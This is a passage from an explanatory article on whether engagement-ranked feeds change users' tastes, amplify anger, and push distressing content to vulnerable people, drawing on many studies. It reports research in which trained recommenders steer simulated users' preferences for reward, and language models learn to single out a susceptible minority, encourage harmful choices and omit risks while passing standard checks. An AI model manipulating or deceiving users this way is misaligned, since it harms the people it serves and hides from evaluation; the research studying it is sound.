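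The result depends on the assumption that seeing opposing views pushes people further towards their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw it partly from a 2018 Twitter experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which Republicans who followed a liberal account became clearly more conservative, while Democrats who followed a conservative account became only slightly more liberal, a change that was not statistically significant. The steering may also have gained little, since a crude rule that showed random articles for the first ten recommendations, and then stuck to the source with the most clicks, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. It also suggests that a company in this position could give up steering without losing much engagement.

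The harm was greater in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote. Its simulated users gradually adopt tastes that suit what the feed shows them. Users with some tastes also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to serve. The researchers scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

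| Recommender | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run training raised engagement by 31 per cent, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The short-sighted recommender shifted users towards the same tastes, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift and cut the long-run recommender's engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

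They also show how a company could check a recommender before releasing it. A model they trained on 7,500 simulated click histories could forecast how those users' tastes would shift under a recommender they had never seen. Some of its estimates were inaccurate, but it ranked the long-run recommenders correctly. With real users, the method would need a reliable account of how tastes turn into clicks, and nobody could check that account by observing tastes directly.

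The researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to steer users. They also built Russell's premise into the simulated users by making some tastes more predictable than others. The simulations are good evidence that reinforcement learning will find a way to steer users if one exists and increases its reward, but they can't show whether real people are like the simulated users.

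### Would a shorter horizon prevent it?

The horizon is how far ahead the training counts rewards. Steering users takes time to produce rewards, so one possible remedy is to keep the horizon short. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this removes some kinds of harmful influence but leaves others in place.

One of their examples is Bob, who at first hates conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100. The system should leave him alone if it is maximising over one step, but converting him gives the higher total over three or more. The researchers prove a general version for cases where the user has two possible sets of preferences and the change is permanent. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without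 it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. The example with 100 recommendations meets this condition, since 0.7 is more than 0.5.

Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system with a horizon of one step chooses it every time, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A company that shortens the horizon to protect Bob may therefore fill his feed with misleading headlines.

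Another approach is to change which of a person's preferences count when they shift over time. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds faults in all of them. Judging everything by the user's final preferences leaves the system free to shape those preferences. Judging by initial preferences seems safer, but it can trap people in views they would have outgrown or push them towards a life they will dislike. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate being one, so an assistant that follows his initial wishes makes him miserable.

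The most cautious objective permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. For Bob, it permits only doing nothing. The researchers conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, which is relevant to whether the harm is inherent in recommenders. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

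### What real feeds optimise

The usual reply to Russell is that most deployed rankers predicted only immediate responses. They estimated how likely a user was to click on the item shown, and their training did not reward them for changing the user. X's published formula still fits this description, since it has no term for how a post will affect the viewer's later tastes.

But the reply is weaker than it was. Carroll and colleagues already described long-run training as a growing trend in 2022, citing work at YouTube and Meta among other examples. In 2023 engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, described a reinforcement learner that adjusts the weights in the ranking score to shorten the time between a user's visits, and reported that it was running across the whole app. TikTok optimises for continued use, which is also a long-term objective. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025)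 describes a newer Kuaishou system that generates recommendations directly and handled about a quarter of requests. The system's training also includes reinforcement learning, but the reward mostly reflects how well each video suits the user now, so using reinforcement learning doesn't by itself mean that a system is optimising for the long run.

In 2025 and 2026, at least some very large platforms use long-term objectives for their feeds, which create the incentive that Russell described. These objectives also reward keeping people satisfied enough to return, and a company can't tell from the return rate alone whether users came back because the feed served them well or because it changed them. Few companies publish the time horizon they train for, so it is hard to say how common these objectives are.

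Direct evidence of changed preferences is even more limited. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments in which people saw a predicted rating and then gave their own. In two of them, participants rated television programmes straight after watching them. Their ratings shifted towards the predictions they had seen. So a recommender can affect how much people say they liked something, but this effect was measured within minutes and may not last, and no system had learned to produce it.

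An analysis of more than 50,000 Amazon customers, republished by HackerNoon, found that it had become harder over time for them to change the preferences the system attributed to them. However, its method selects an unusual group of customers, and the paper warns against generalising from them.

A feed can make people more predictable without changing what they want. Someone who discovers a good YouTube channel through a recommendation will reliably click on its next video, but they may have already liked that kind of video and not known the channel existed. To show that preferences changed, a study would have to separate new tastes from new information, which click records rarely allow.

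### A campaign that changed the feed

A large field experiment shows how difficult that separation is. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign that a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one clip.

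The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the group with the bonus used the app 14.75 per cent more in the small hours, and 2.18 per cent more overall. In the eighth week after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. The effect on overall use lasted about six weeks.

Their feeds also changed over the eight weeks after the campaign. The share of recommendations about games rose by 3.9 per cent and anime by 2.5 per cent, while books fell by 2.4 per cent and current affairs by 1.3 per cent. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content.

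Luo and colleagues think the system found an existing taste for celebrity content and didn't create a new one. In their account, it had been showing some users too little of this content to learn that they liked it. The campaign in effect forced it to explore, and it updated its recommendations based on users' responses. This didn't require the system to optimise for long-term effects, since the platform ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted actions, much as X does.

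The increase in use is convincing because the platform assigned users at random, but the explanation is less certain. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, far less than the share of games. Some of the change in the mix of videos could also come from the extra hours, since people who stay up later may watch different things at 3 a.m. and the system takes the time of day into account. The researchers expected the largest shift among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their estimates are consistent with this but are not statistically significant.

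In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better matching, but a change in habits could have the same effect. It would be easier to tell whether users' tastes had changed if the platform had also recorded what they searched for or watched elsewhere.

The study also did not measure sleep or satisfaction. Some users may have been happy with their new feed, while others may have spent two months going to bed later than they meant to. The platform had launched the campaign to reduce late-night use, but a recommender learns from responses to a health message as it does from responses to any other video. The feeds stayed changed for weeks after the campaign ended, which a test that stopped with the campaign would have missed.

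### Users who are easiest to influence

Averages over 100,000 people can also hide a small group for whom the system behaves quite differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom discussed temptations such as drugs or theft. Most of these users approved of sound advice, but the rest, only 2 per cent in one version, approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

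The model learned to recognise that 2 per cent from cues in the conversation and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no differently than before training.

This happened although the training looked only one reply ahead, so the model could not earn more reward by changing anyone. Instead, it identified users who already had a weakness and indulged it. The model did learn to steer users in a different set of conversations, where they were undecided about, for example, trying a cigarette. Users who went ahead rated the chatbot higher afterwards, and it learned to persuade more of them by leaving out the risks. The researchers concede that this second set-up is unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, which produced little further harm, but the training was too unstable for that result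 to be reassuring.

Williams and colleagues point out that recommender systems learn in similar ways to chatbots. Companies either deploy them and retrain them on users' responses, or train them on simulated users. A feed can only select posts, not write them, so it has fewer ways to influence someone than a chatbot does. But it may have years of data on a person's behaviour from which to learn what they find hard to resist.

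The experiment used another language model instead of real people to supply the approval, and the researchers had to assume that some users would reward harmful advice. If even a small minority do so on a real platform, the usual measures could easily fail to detect it. Two per cent of a service with a billion users is 20 million people, but if the feed served them badly and everyone else well, the average satisfaction score would barely change.

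## Do engagement-ranked feeds amplify anger and hostility?

Researchers can measure amplification by comparing what a feed shows someone with what the same person would have seen under a different ranking. A feed amplifies a kind of post if it shows more of it than the comparison feed does. For example, if three of the first ten posts in someone's engagement-ranked feed are angry, compared with two of the ten newest posts from the accounts they follow, the ranking has amplified angry posts by 50%.

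Older studies mostly lacked such a comparison. Several found that emotional posts get more engagement, though replications had mixed results. Even a solid correlation would not show that the ranking promotes these posts, because people may have chosen to follow accounts that write emotionally, and their feeds would then be emotional in any order.

### Twitter's ranking against the newest posts

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, dealt with this problem by collecting two feeds from each person. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. The participants said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the top of each person's engagement-ranked feed, covering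 the page so that they couldn't read ahead. At the same time, the researchers fetched the newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They left out advertisements.

Participants then rated the first ten tweets from each feed, shuffled together. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged its leaning, whether it attacked the author's opponents, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each political side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, and their significant results stayed significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. Milli and colleagues published the final version of the study in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2025.

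The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
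| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
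| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the feeds were identical. For political tweets alone, the figure is about 70 per cent. Twitter's ranking clearly favoured angry tweets, but the chronological feed had plenty of them too.

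The ranking amplified anger about twice as much as sadness or anxiety. Participants' politics could have affected which tweets they judged angry, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets and got similar results. GPT-4 has its own biases and had no access to images or links, but its errors are unlikely to match those of several hundred Twitter users.

The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back, and people in a good mood seemed more likely to return. Readers were slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

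Participants only slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, and among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For political tweets, the ranking therefore did well on revealed preference and badly on stated preference, as predicted by the theory that engagement is a flawed proxy.

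The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Fifty-six per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent of the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Rating twenty tweets one after another is tedious and unlike scrolling past them. Another audit found that people view about 30 tweets per session, so the first ten are only part of a normal visit. However, the results held when the researchers counted only the first five.

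### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from participants' answers about which tweets they wanted. The researchers scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more. Each person's new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty they had rated, with ties broken at random.

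The new feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, both in the tweets and among readers, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer insults aimed at Democrats but about as many aimed at Republicans. The new feed did no more than Twitter's to improve how readers felt about the other side.

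So people want some of the hostility in their feeds. This complicates the idea that engagement ranking exploits impulses that users would reject on reflection. Amanda Agan and colleagues had found evidence for that idea on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for political groups, and suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly a deliberate choice.

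Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, and they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, around half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked. People might welcome a civil post from a political opponent if those tweets included one. A platform that starts with more than a thousand candidate posts could look for such posts, but it would have to predict which ones a user wants from very few stated preferences.

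### Replies and values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values rather than about individual posts. They recruited 715 Americans who were active on X in September and October 2024, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Stanford HAI describes the participants as randomly selected, but quotas make a sample resemble the population only on the traits they cover.

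Each participant filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, including tolerance, humility, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their Following feed, which shows accounts they have chosen, and their For You feed, which is ranked by engagement. The researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values and compared the scores with each participant's answers.

The posts that the ranking was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with the user's values, while posts from accounts the user followed tended to reflect them. For example, someone who values tolerance highly might follow people who share that view and still see many posts calling for toughness in the For You feed.

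The researchers trace the conflict to replies. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they often replied to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but Epstein sees some evidence that the ranking learns more from them than from more common reactions, so that an angry reply to a post brings the user more posts of that kind.

A small number of replies could strongly affect ranking on X because its ranking score is a weighted sum in which a reply counts for more than a like. The weights X used in autumn 2024 are not public, but in those it published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 likes. If 6.8 per cent of a user's predicted reactions were replies and the rest were likes, replies would supply about two thirds of the total score under the 2023 weights and about 42 per cent under the August 2026 weights, in which a reply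 counted as much as ten likes.

Epstein calls the study observational, and its data can't fully establish this loop. People may reply to posts they dislike because their feeds are full of them for some other reason. An experiment could settle this by having the ranking system ignore some users' replies and checking whether those users saw fewer posts they dislike, but only X could run it on its own system.

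Users may also want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who values tolerance may want to know what intolerant politicians are saying, and may think it worthwhile to answer them. The 2023 study is more informative about what users want, because its participants reported directly whether they wanted each tweet.

The pattern appeared across the political spectrum but was stronger among Democrats, who replied to much of the conflicting material in their feeds. Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content, which gives Democrats more to disagree with, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they oppose. Comparing how often each party's supporters reply to posts that conflict equally with their values would help distinguish between these explanations.

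The best support for the role of replies came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded in August 2026 that the feed had once favoured replies but no longer did. He said that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that attract attention by making people angry, and that the company knew angry replies led people to see more of it. In July X had therefore boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for posts by a user's friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

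The photograph and the argument from the earlier example show what such a boost might do. Under X's August weights for likes and replies, the photograph scored 0.075 and the argument 0.16. Suppose a friend posted the photograph and a stranger posted the argument. If the boost multiplies the friend's reply term by 15, the photograph rises to 0.425 and ranks well above the argument. But if the argument also came from a friend, it would score 2.26, more than five times as much as the photograph. The change could therefore promote friends' arguments even though it pushes strangers' arguments down.

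The statement that 404 Media quotes does not include X's method for measuring ragebait, so outsiders can't check the size of that reduction. The study describes the feed of autumn 2024, which X has since rebuilt. Repeating the study on the present feed would be the obvious check.

### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

Both studies measure amplification against the newest posts from followed accounts. That comparison controls for whom people follow at the time, but the chronological feed is also biased. It gives the most space to the accounts that post most often. The engagement ranking has also shaped it, because people tend to follow accounts they first saw in their ranked feed.

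If angry posts reach more people, some users will also write more of them, and those posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Suppose that 10 per cent of posts were angry before a platform introduced ranking. Once users have adjusted, 20 per cent of posts in the chronological feed are angry, and 30 per cent in the ranked feed. The ranked feed's share is only 1.5 times the chronological feed's, even though ranking has tripled it from the original 10 per cent. Comparing the two feeds can therefore understate the effect of ranking over several years.

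Comparing X's For You feed with its chronological feed can also overstate the effect of ordering. The For You feed adds posts from strangers, while the chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts. If strangers' posts are angrier on average, some of the difference comes from including them, and a company could reduce it by showing fewer of them without changing the ranking weights.

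### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building the feeds themselves. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, makes its public posts available to outsiders and lets them write their own ranking software. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, used this to run an eight-week experiment around the American presidential election of November 2024. They recruited 2,000 Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and assigned each of them at random to one of three feeds:

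- The engagement-ranked feed started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, and selected those most similar to posts the participant had liked before.
- The chronological feed showed recent posts sampled from the whole of Bluesky, so it reflected what people on the network were writing, whether or not the participant followed them.
- The "diversified extremity" feed also began with engaging posts, but it lowered political and social posts that were toxic or came from very prolific accounts, and raised those that were constructive.

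This study uses its chronological feed to measure how far a ranked feed departs from the conversation on the network as a whole, whereas the Twitter and X studies measure how far it departs from posts by the accounts a person has chosen.

Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts used political language and 6 per cent were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). The engagement-ranked feed showed more of both, and more posts about social groups, morality and emotion. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the largest increases over the chronological feed were in moral outrage and political content, which rose by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Kellogg Insight gives a different post-election increase for political posts, 57.3 per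 cent. Even the lower figure would take political posts from about a quarter of a feed to nearly two fifths.

At the peak, 15.8 per cent of posts from accounts that participants did not follow were toxic, compared with 10 per cent of posts from accounts they followed. The gap lasted throughout the study and appeared in all three feeds.

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the feeds caused these differences. About a fifth of those who started using their assigned feed dropped out, but the rate did not differ significantly between groups. It is less certain that the results apply to commercial platforms. Bluesky's users lean left, and its activity grew more than tenfold around the time of the study as people left X. The feed also imitated commercial ranking only roughly, since it relied on popularity and past likes and did not separately predict replies, as X does.

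That last difference suggests that feeds can amplify anger in more than one way. Epstein and colleagues link the conflict on X to replies, while likes mostly went to posts that people agreed with. The Bluesky feed amplified outrage even though it selected posts similar to ones the participant had liked. On a network of mostly like-minded people, a post attacking the other side can get many likes. A platform that stopped rewarding replies would remove the anger that comes from quarrels but could still amplify outrage that its users agree with.

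### What changed for the Bluesky users

Participants on the engagement-ranked feed came to believe that supporters of the parties disliked each other more. To the researchers' surprise, they also thought other users were less tolerant of toxic political posts than the chronological group did, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and they underestimated how acceptable people really found such posts. Northwestern University quotes Brady describing an overestimate, but Kellogg Insight reports an underestimate, which matches the figures in the study's supplement. Brady's explanation in Kellogg Insight is that toxic posts often attract public criticism, so people who see more of them also see more disapproval.

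Seeing more toxic posts also did not raise people's estimates of how common such posts were. Before the election, the chronological group overestimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points, and the group shown more toxic posts overestimated it by nearly 4 points less. After the election, the two groups' estimates no longer differed significantly.

Participants on the engagement-ranked feed did not become more hostile in their own posting, liking or sharing. The clearest differences in the supplement show that they engaged less with negative and toxic posts than the chronological group did, although Brady and colleagues had expected them to engage more with emotional, moral and toxic posts. Hardly anyone engaged with such posts at all. A small number of users wrote them and a small number reacted, and the ranking then spread the posts to everyone else, so a person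 on this kind of feed who never clicks on an angry post can still see many of them.

The diversified extremity feed was meant to reduce this influence. It penalised accounts that posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1 per cent on Bluesky. The adjustments for content were small, at least in the pilot version, which multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965 for a purely toxic post and 1.02 for a purely constructive one. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes would then rank like an ordinary post with about 785, and a purely constructive one like an ordinary post with about 1,150.

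Participants with this feed saw less toxic and outraged content than those on the engagement-ranked feed. They judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, but their estimates of how common such posts were did not improve. After the election, they reported enjoying Bluesky more.

Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team had made no top-down decision about content and had only evened out the influence of different users. That is hard to reconcile with a formula that penalises toxicity directly. Because the feed also penalised prolific accounts, the experiment can't show how much each penalty contributed. Knowing this would be useful because a limit on prolific accounts needs no judgement about what counts as toxic.

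The redesign also showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-ranked feed, although it was meant to promote them. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. About a tenth of the posts that their software labelled constructive also expressed outrage, which engagement ranking amplifies. Prolific accounts also wrote more constructive and more toxic posts than other accounts, so penalising these accounts removed some of both.

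The study required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. The groups logged in about equally often, but because of this requirement, that may not show whether a calmer feed would reduce use of a platform. People who are free to leave might behave differently. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from people without setting them a quota, those people spent less time on Facebook.

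### From amplification to harm

A feed that shows more hostile posts does not necessarily make its users more hostile. The Twitter participants felt worse about the other side immediately after reading particular tweets, but the researchers did not check whether the feeling lasted until the next day. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-ranked feed had no statistically significant effect on how extreme participants' opinions were on abortion, immigration, gun control and other issues. The average difference was less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

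Experiments have had mixed results on whether changing people's feeds affects their feelings towards the opposing party. Milli and colleagues cite one on Facebook and Instagram that changed feeds for up to three months without significantly affecting these feelings. In a newer experiment on X, described by Walter Beckwith in a news release for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a browser extension changed how much hostile political content people saw, and their feelings shifted within days. The results may be compatible, because switching to another feed changes many things at once, while the extension targeted hostile posts.

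Some of the anger may also be warranted. A post about a real injustice can make people angry and still be worth reading, and a feed with more politics in the weeks around an election may help some voters. None of the three studies assessed whether the outraged posts were accurate or important. Milli and colleagues did ask readers whether they wanted them, and for political tweets, readers preferred the most recent ones from people they followed to the ones Twitter chose.

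## Do feeds give distressing content to people who are already anxious?

Engagement ranking tends to concentrate distressing content among the people who already worry about its subject, because it gives each person more of whatever holds their attention, and people find it hard to ignore what worries them. If 3 per cent of the videos an app shows are about dieting, most people may see almost none while people with eating disorders see a great many, rather than everyone seeing a few.

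### How lingering becomes a recommendation

Suppose someone with palpitations opens TikTok and sees a 30-second video about the early signs of heart disease. The app may have picked it because it is popular, or to learn what a new user likes. The viewer watches to the end while checking their pulse. They don't like, share or comment on the video, but the app records 30 seconds of viewing. A nursing student who watched it to revise for an exam would leave the same record.

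A much simplified ranker shows what can happen next. It orders videos by expected viewing time alone, and after each video it moves its estimate for that subject a quarter of the way towards the time the viewer spent. The estimates start at 12 seconds for comedy and 8 for heart disease, so comedy ranks higher. Watching the heart video for 30 seconds raises the heart disease estimate to 13.5, which puts such videos at the top of the feed. Another 30-second viewing raises it to 17.6. If the viewer then decides to stop and swipes the next one away after 2 seconds, the estimate falls only to 13.7, which is still above comedy. A second 2-second swipe lowers it to 10.8, below comedy.

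A feed can give distressing content to anxious people without anyone intending it and without a label for anxiety. Neither X's list of predicted actions nor TikTok's simplified formula includes a term for how the viewer feels. The effect can also spread to related subjects. If people who watch videos about heart disease also tend to watch videos about panic attacks, the two kinds may have similar embeddings, and someone who watches one kind will start to get both.

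Users describe much the same process. For *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (2025), Parnell, Hunt and colleagues interviewed 17 people aged 18 to 25 in Britain who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. The participants described a strong impulse to watch videos about eating disorders even when they felt the videos were bad for them. "You know you shouldn't, but you do," one said. EDRi's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed risks pushing children and young people towards harmful* includes an account from Luis, a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, who said a single video can start the process if it catches your attention, even if you don't like it.

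Users can't see the ranking, so they can only guess how it works, but their guesses fit what tests have found. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation that used more than 100 automated accounts to show that watch time plays a central role in TikTok's recommendations.

### The feeds of people with eating disorders

The strongest evidence on what feeds show different people comes from data that real users hand over. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy people. They counted videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, as well as "toxic" videos that promote eating disorders.

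Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) report in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of the field, that TikTok delivered disproportionately more of all four kinds of content to the people with eating disorders. The two groups used the app for statistically identical amounts of time, so heavier use doesn't explain the gap. Likes don't explain it either, because people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than the others to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. Griffiths et al. suggest that the system was responding to passive signals such as watch time.

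That is plausible, but a comparison with likes can't establish it. The participants may also have searched for dieting videos, or followed people who make them, long before the study began. The sample was small, and people whose feeds are full of dieting videos may have been more likely to volunteer for a study about dieting.

*Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a month of TikTok data from 42 people with eating disorders, who resemble the 2024 group so closely that they may be the same people. Videos with hashtags that promote eating disorders made up only 1.2 per cent of the average participant's feed, or 39 videos in the month. The share was 0.3 per cent or less for half the participants, but 20 per cent for one. These figures exclude any video whose maker left out the hashtags or used a code word.

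People who received more of these videos also received more videos about recovering from an eating disorder. The correlation between the two counts was 0.91, or 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used TikTok. A system that groups videos by who watches them is unlikely to separate the two kinds, since both appeal to people with eating disorders. Half of 250 posts with recovery hashtags also contained something that could reinforce the illness, such as calorie counts or before-and-after pictures. A person looking for help with recovery may therefore also see content that makes the illness worse.

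Among these 42 people, those with worse symptoms did not receive more videos of either kind. The sample was too small to detect anything but a fairly strong link, so this is only weak evidence that feeds don't show more of these videos to people with worse symptoms. The 2026 review also describes a study by Strickland and colleagues of 252 female undergraduates, in which those who began with more disordered eating went on to engage more with restrictive dieting content over nine weeks. This suggests that at least part of the association arises because the illness affects what appears in the feed.

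### What Instagram showed unhappy teenagers

Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal document in which Meta's own researchers found a similar pattern on Instagram. During the 2023–2024 school year, the researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then manually sampled the posts those teenagers saw there over three months. They looked for posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating.

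The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta*, which carries more of the Reuters text, reports that eating disorder content made up 10.5 per cent of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, and 3.3 per cent of what the others saw. If both groups looked at about the same number of posts, a fifth of the teenagers received more than two fifths of this material. Posts that Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering made up 27 per cent of what the teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, and 13.6 per cent of what the others saw.

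This sample is more than ten times the size of the TikTok study's, and Meta could see what its users saw without relying on hashtags. But the researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction, because unhappy teenagers might be seeking the material out. They also grouped teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, so someone who had no earlier worries but felt worse because of the many posts about bodies they saw would count as vulnerable. Some of the posts may have come from accounts the teenagers had chosen to follow, and the published figures don't separate those from recommendations.

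In *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, a survey of TikTok users, 51.7 per cent said they came across videos about body image, diet or fitness without searching for them. This is some evidence that users' own behaviour doesn't fully explain why they see these videos, but the survey relies on memory, and few people would remember lingering on similar videos.

### Test accounts that linger on purpose

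A new test account has no viewing history and doesn't reflect a real person's illness, so researchers can change one behaviour and see how the feed responds. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 such accounts on TikTok in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, using phrases such as "mental health advice". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day, adjusting its viewing time based on whether a language model judged each video to be about mental health. The accounts didn't like or follow anything.

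| Behaviour | Time on mental health videos | Time on other videos | Mental health videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingering | about 32 seconds | about 7 seconds | about 45% |
| Treating all videos alike | 6–8 seconds | 6–8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Avoiding | about 7 seconds | about 32 seconds | 11–13% |

All the accounts received similar amounts of distressing content on the first day. The amount rose over several days for accounts that lingered on it, while for those that skipped it, the amount dropped sharply on the second day and stayed low. Because the researchers assigned the behaviour, the experiment shows that viewing time alone can more than double the amount of such content. It also shows that skipping reduces it, at least when software skips it every time.

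The accounts' searches made little difference to the amount but affected the mix. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones. Potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm, continued to appear in every group.

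Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on a feed, since no feed stopped showing mental health videos entirely. Their design can't show this, because every account made a search. A new account that never searched might also get a feed with 11 per cent of its videos about mental health. The labels are also rough. "Potentially harmful" covers self-diagnosis and relentless positivity, which were more common than self-harm, and the language model was only moderately good at spotting harmful videos when checked against a person's labels.

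Amnesty International's tests used fewer accounts and produced more alarming results. In its 2023 research, accounts posing as 13-year-olds signalled an interest in mental health, and within 20 minutes more than half of the videos they were shown were about mental health struggles. Amnesty repeated the exercise in France with three accounts for *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). A researcher watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. Within 15 to 20 minutes the feeds showed almost nothing but mental health videos, up to half of them sad or depressive. Within three hours, all three accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. Amnesty calls this a rabbit hole, meaning a run of ever more similar recommendations that is hard to leave.

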